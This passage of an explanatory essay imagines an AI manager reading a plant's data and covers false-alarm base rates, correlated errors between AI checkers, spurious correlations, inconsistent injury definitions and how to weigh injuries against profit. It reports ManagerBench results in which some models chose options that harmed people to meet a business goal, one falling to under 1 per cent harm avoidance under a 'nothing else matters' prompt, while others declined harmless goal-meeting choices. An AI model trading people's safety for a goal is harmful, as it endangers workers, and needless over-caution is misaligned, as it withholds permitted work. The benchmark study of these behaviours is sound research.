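Whether a summary is lossy also depends on the stakes. In the earlier example of 1,000 nights on reactor 3, the manager did best to skip the larger batch both after warm nights without an alarm and after nights with one. Merging these as "not cool" would cost nothing. But suppose the loss from running a batch through a scaled line fell from $50,000 to $40,000. The manager should then run the larger batch after the 110 nights with an alarm, which would earn $900,000 and lose $800,000, and still skip it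 after warm nights without an alarm. The merged category would now be lossy, even though the reactor and its records had not changed.

### Ten warnings among ten million events

Even a perfect reader raises false alarms, because a harmless event and the first sign of an accident can leave almost the same record. Suppose the plant logs 10 million events a day, and ten of them are precursors, events that can lead to an accident. A detector that catches 99 per cent of the precursors and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless events will average 9.9 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones a day.

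| Harmless events wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 9.9 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 9.9 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 9.9 | 50% |

The false-flag rate has to fall to about one in a million for half the alarms to be true. Catching every precursor instead of 99 per cent would add only one true alarm every ten days.

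*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this calculation for a small computer network with a million log records and two break-ins a day. If each break-in affected ten records, even a detector that caught every affected record could wrongly flag no more than one record in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Security teams still face this problem. *CORTEX* (2025) describes centres that receive tens of thousands of alerts a day, and cites estimates of the proportion of false alerts that range from 40 to nearly 99 per cent.

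Axelsson expected faster computers to make things worse, since they would produce more records without a matching rise in break-ins. Likewise, if the plant logs ten times as many events and the number of precursors stays at ten, the false alarms rise to 100,000. But more data about the same events can help. A pressure spike may be ambiguous alone, but it is less so if the pump also sounds rough. So greater reading capacity reduces false alarms when the manager uses it to learn more about each event, and increases them when the manager only watches more events.

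The manager could require stronger signs before it raises an alarm. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), a high reporting threshold misses serious events, especially ones nobody anticipated, while a low one can overload the reporting system and lead people to think it has little value.

An AI manager can handle alarms better than a human one because it can investigate every alarm without getting tired or cynical. The simplest agent in a recent test of security alerts used about 5,000 tokens per alert. At that rate, investigating 10,000 daily alarms with Claude Fable 5.2 would cost about $400 a day, ignoring the higher price of output tokens. The alarms the AI didn't dismiss would then go to people, who might have to open up a pump to check.

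A second detector as good as the first would be enough if the two made their mistakes independently. Only one harmless event in a million would fool both, leaving ten false alarms a day. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for the general case. If two checkers wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the probability that both accept it is

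p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With both rates at one in 1,000, a correlation of just 0.01 would raise the plant's false alarms from ten a day to 110, and a correlation of 0.25 would raise them to about 2,500. Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.25 between the answers of open models that judged the same factual claims. Those models erred far more often than once in 1,000 answers, so the figure may not apply here, but even a very small correlation would make the second check much less useful. Adding more checkers has limited benefit. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent judges, and all nine were wrong on 5 per cent of the items.

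A second look is more useful if it brings in new evidence. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, gave agents 1,247 computer-security alerts, 225 of them caused by an attack, and let them search the surrounding records. Five common designs, all using the older model GPT-4.1, each missed at least 40 per cent of the attack alerts. They often took an empty search result as a sign that nothing was wrong. Together, the two designs that reviewed their own decisions corrected 41 mistakes and changed 211 right answers to wrong ones.

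Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which a separate agent challenges each proposed decision and a judge demands stronger evidence for dismissing an alert than for passing it on. With the same model, the system missed 3.1 per cent of the attack alerts and wrongly passed on about 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. If it did as well on the plant's alarms, the staff would receive about 120 false alarms and nearly ten true ones a day, which they could manage.

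In this sample, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules for web-server errors, and no harmless alert came from either rule. A one-line program that forwarded every web-server error would have beaten all the agents. The test shows that the new design avoids some bad habits, but it is weak evidence about whether the design can tell a precursor from a harmless event that looks the same.

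Showing that a system meets the one-in-a-million standard is also difficult. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 correctly dismissed all 50 harmless alerts in one dataset. A system that wrongly flagged one harmless alert in 100 would still dismiss all 50 correctly 60 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate of wrong flags is below one in a million, the plant would have to run about three million harmless events through the system without a mistake, and somebody would have to know that they were all harmless.

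### Patterns that arise by chance

A detector looks for signs chosen in advance. An AI manager could also search the raw data for connections that nobody suspects, which is one of the main reasons to have it read the data directly. But a wider search finds more coincidences.

The plant's 10,000 sensors form about 50 million pairs. Suppose the manager checks each pair for a connection, using a test that unrelated sensors pass by chance one time in 1,000. Even if none of the sensors were connected, about 50,000 pairs would pass. *Caveat emptor* (2019), a paper on the use of big data in international development, warns that anyone who tests many hypotheses on one dataset is likely to find false results that look statistically significant.

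Some patterns are mathematically unavoidable. Among any six sensors, for example, there are always either three that are all connected to one another or three with no connections among them. *Using Ramsey theory to measure unavoidable spurious correlations in Big Data* (2017) applies the branch of mathematics behind this fact to large datasets. According to *The Biological Consequences of the Computational World* (2017), a big enough database contains long-lasting correlations even if a random generator produced it. But the database would have to be enormous, so the plant would run into ordinary coincidences long before these guaranteed ones.

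The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the acceptable risk of a false finding by the number of tests. To keep the risk of any false finding at 5 per cent across 50 million pairs, the manager can accept only results that chance would produce at most once in a billion tests.

Many real connections fail that test as well. Suppose a connection's expected effect is four times the standard error, which is the typical size of chance variation. A single planned test at the 5 per cent level would detect it 98 per cent of the time, but the corrected test would detect it less than 2 per cent of the time. Getting back to 98 per cent would take about four times as much data, such as four years of records instead of one.

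A more lenient method limits the share of findings that are false. If 1,000 connections of this strength exist and the manager accepts one false finding in ten, it will find about 130 of them, along with 14 coincidences, and miss the other 87 per cent.

Knowing the plant helps more than either method. If the manager tests only 50 pairs that engineers have some reason to connect, such as units that take catalyst from the same supplier, the Bonferroni correction is much milder and the test detects the same connection 76 per cent of the time. This partly supports Patel's remark that a bottleneck can force useful compression. However, the manager would never test a connection that no engineer had thought of.

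The manager can also treat each finding as a guess and check it against next month's data, or change the cooling flow and see what happens.

### The same word for different events

If the company owns other plants, the manager will want to compare them, but raw totals can mislead even when every plant uses the same counting method.

| | North: workers | North: injuries | South: workers | South: injuries |
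|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control room | 900 | 9 | 500 | 4 |
| Maintenance | 100 | 6 | 500 | 25 |
| Total | 1,000 | 15 | 1,000 | 29 |

South is safer than North in both kinds of work. It has nearly twice as many injuries because it has more maintenance staff, whose work is riskier. The usual remedy is to calculate how many injuries each plant would have with the same mix of workers. With 700 workers in the control room and 300 in maintenance, North would have 25 injuries and South about 21.

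Eurostat's *Accidents at work statistics* (2023) applies this method to EU countries, adjusting each country's rate as if it had the same mix of industries as the EU as a whole. The adjusted figures for 2021 still show 3,364 non-fatal accidents per 100,000 workers in France and 52 in Romania. French workers are unlikely to have 65 times as many accidents, especially as both countries had more than three deaths per 100,000 workers before adjustment. Eurostat suggests that the very low figures partly reflect under-reporting. Countries with insurance-based systems that pay victims significant compensation for reported accidents, including France, tend to have the highest rates.

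Definitions can differ within a single company. Geddert, Dekker and Rae (2021), in *How Does Selective Reporting Distort Understanding of Workplace Injuries?*, matched an Australian drilling company's injury records with those of the state insurer. The company defined a "recordable" injury as one that needed more than first aid or led to lost time, so every injury with an insurance claim should have qualified. Of 53 injuries, the company had classed ten as recordable, 21 as first aid, 21 as not related to work and one as a near miss.

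The errors varied with the type of injury. The company classed 57 per cent of pinch and crush injuries as recordable, but only 5 per cent of injuries from exertion and none of the five most expensive back injuries. A manager who read only the recordable cases might have bought better gloves when the larger problem was lifting.

The company also rated how serious each incident was. Overall, its ratings had a similar spread to ratings based on the cost of the claims, but different injuries were rated high in each set, which a comparison of totals could not have revealed. Agreement on individual cases, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.01, barely better than chance. This was one company with few injuries, and a claim's cost is only a rough guide to how severe the injury was.

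An AI manager could do this matching for every injury at every site, which would be an improvement. It would still have to decide whether a back that has worsened over ten years of lifting is a work injury. The insurer and the company had both looked at such cases and disagreed. The manager could apply either definition consistently, but the records don't determine which one it should use.

Sometimes a later reader can't apply one definition to every site's records, because the sites gathered different evidence. Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2012) spent about 855 hours observing 17 English intensive care units that were reporting bloodstream infections from central lines, the tubes that deliver drugs into large veins. All the units had the same written definitions, but Dixon-Woods (2013) explains in *What counts?* that doctors differed in how many samples they sent to the laboratory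 and how readily they treated a suspected infection. Some units left out patients whose lines had been in for only a few hours, while others left out unusually complicated cases.

The researchers found little sign that anyone had manipulated the figures. Most of the variation came from ordinary differences in how the units worked. If one unit took two blood samples and another took one, an AI manager can't work out what the second unit's missing sample would have shown. It could ask all the units to follow the same procedure in future, but this would take some extra laboratory time, and the old figures would still be hard to compare.

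### How much each loss should count

Suppose the manager has solved all of these problems and knows that reactor 3 will have about ten near misses next week if it keeps running. It also knows from long experience at comparable plants that one in 200 near misses of this kind turns into a serious injury. It can keep the reactor running or stop it for a week to repair the cooling line.

| Consequence | Keep running | Stop for a week |
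|---|---|---|
| Expected serious injuries | 0.05 | 0 |
| Lost profit | $0 | $500,000 |
| Contractors' lost wages | $0 | $100,000 |

To compare the options, the manager needs to put the consequences on one scale. Two possible weightings lead to opposite decisions:

| Weighting | Cost of running | Cost of stopping | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury counts as $5 million, and contractors' wages don't count | $250,000 | $500,000 | Keep running |
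| A serious injury counts as $15 million, and contractors' wages count in full | $750,000 | $600,000 | Stop |

Under the first weighting, the manager should stop production when it expects more than 20 near misses a week, and under the second when it expects more than eight. More reading could settle the decision if it showed that the true number was three or 30, because both weightings would then give the same answer. If the number is between eight and 20, the weightings will give different answers even if the manager knows every fact about the plant.

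The second weighting also treats a dollar of a contractor's wages as equal to a dollar of profit. Arguably, losing a week's pay hurts a contractor more than losing the same sum hurts a shareholder. If the contractors' wages count triple, stopping costs $800,000 and running becomes the better choice again. But the contractors are probably also among those most at risk of injury, so it isn't obvious that running would benefit them.

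Weights can be hard to spot because they are often built into a score. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that handle security alerts, combines the share of real attacks an agent catches with the share of false alarms it dismisses. A number called β, set to 3 in the benchmark, determines how much more the first share matters. If one agent catches 95 per cent of attacks and dismisses half the false alarms, and another catches 80 per cent and dismisses 95 per cent, the first scores higher with β at 3 (0.87 to 0.81), but the second scores higher with β at 1 (0.87 to 0.66).

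A language model that receives no explicit weights for competing goals will still act as if it had some. In *ManagerBench*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2025) gave models invented management dilemmas in which the option that met the business goal would harm people. In a second set, that option would damage only cheap, replaceable objects, so a sensible manager would choose it.

| Model | Avoided harming people | Met the goal when only objects were at risk |
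|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 13% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 87% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 97% |

When the researchers asked which option was more harmful, the models mostly agreed with people. They differed in how much harm they would accept to reach the goal. Adding an instruction to achieve the goal because "nothing else matters" cut Gemini's figure for avoiding harm from 56 per cent to under 1 per cent, while Claude's fell only to 90 per cent. These models are more than a year old, and the test allowed just two options per case, whereas a real manager could look for a third. But a company that switched its AI manager to another model might change how readily the plant stops production without anyone deciding to.

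One reply is that the manager can learn the right weights from the company's past decisions. Suppose the plant once gave up $500,000 to avoid an expected 0.125 serious injuries, which implies that it valued avoiding an injury at $4 million or more. Another time, it refused to spend $500,000 to avoid an expected 0.025 injuries, which implies a value below $20 million. Weightings of $5 million and $15 million both fit these decisions. If the decisions were consistent, a longer history would narrow the range, and an AI manager could read all of it.

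It would also have to know what the people who made those decisions believed. If they thought the risk in the second case was half its true size, their refusal is consistent with valuing an injury at up to $40 million. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that an observer can't separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it by looking at behaviour alone, even by favouring simple explanations. The observer also needs assumptions about how people go wrong. And the company may regret some of its decisions. A manager that learned from NASA's launch approvals before *Challenger* would have learned to accept too much risk, or to underestimate it.

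Specific written policy avoids some of this guesswork. A figure is more useful than "Safety is our first priority", which, taken literally, would keep the plant shut permanently. In recent years the US Department of Transportation has valued preventing a death at about $13 million when assessing new rules, while its British counterpart has used about £2 million. An AI manager could apply either figure more consistently than most people would, and it could report how close each decision came to going the other way. In the example, it could tell the board that the choice depends on whether avoiding a serious injury is worth more than $12 million, once the contractors' wages are counted in full.

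But the two governments' figures differ several-fold, so a company that adopts one is still making a choice. Policies also have gaps. For example, a policy that puts a price on injuries to employees may not cover contractors or people who live downwind.

The manager could also ask everyone affected. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 staff would rather keep reactor 3 running, and the 40 who work beside it would rather shut it down. A majority vote gives each person the same weight, even though those 40 would bear most of the risk.
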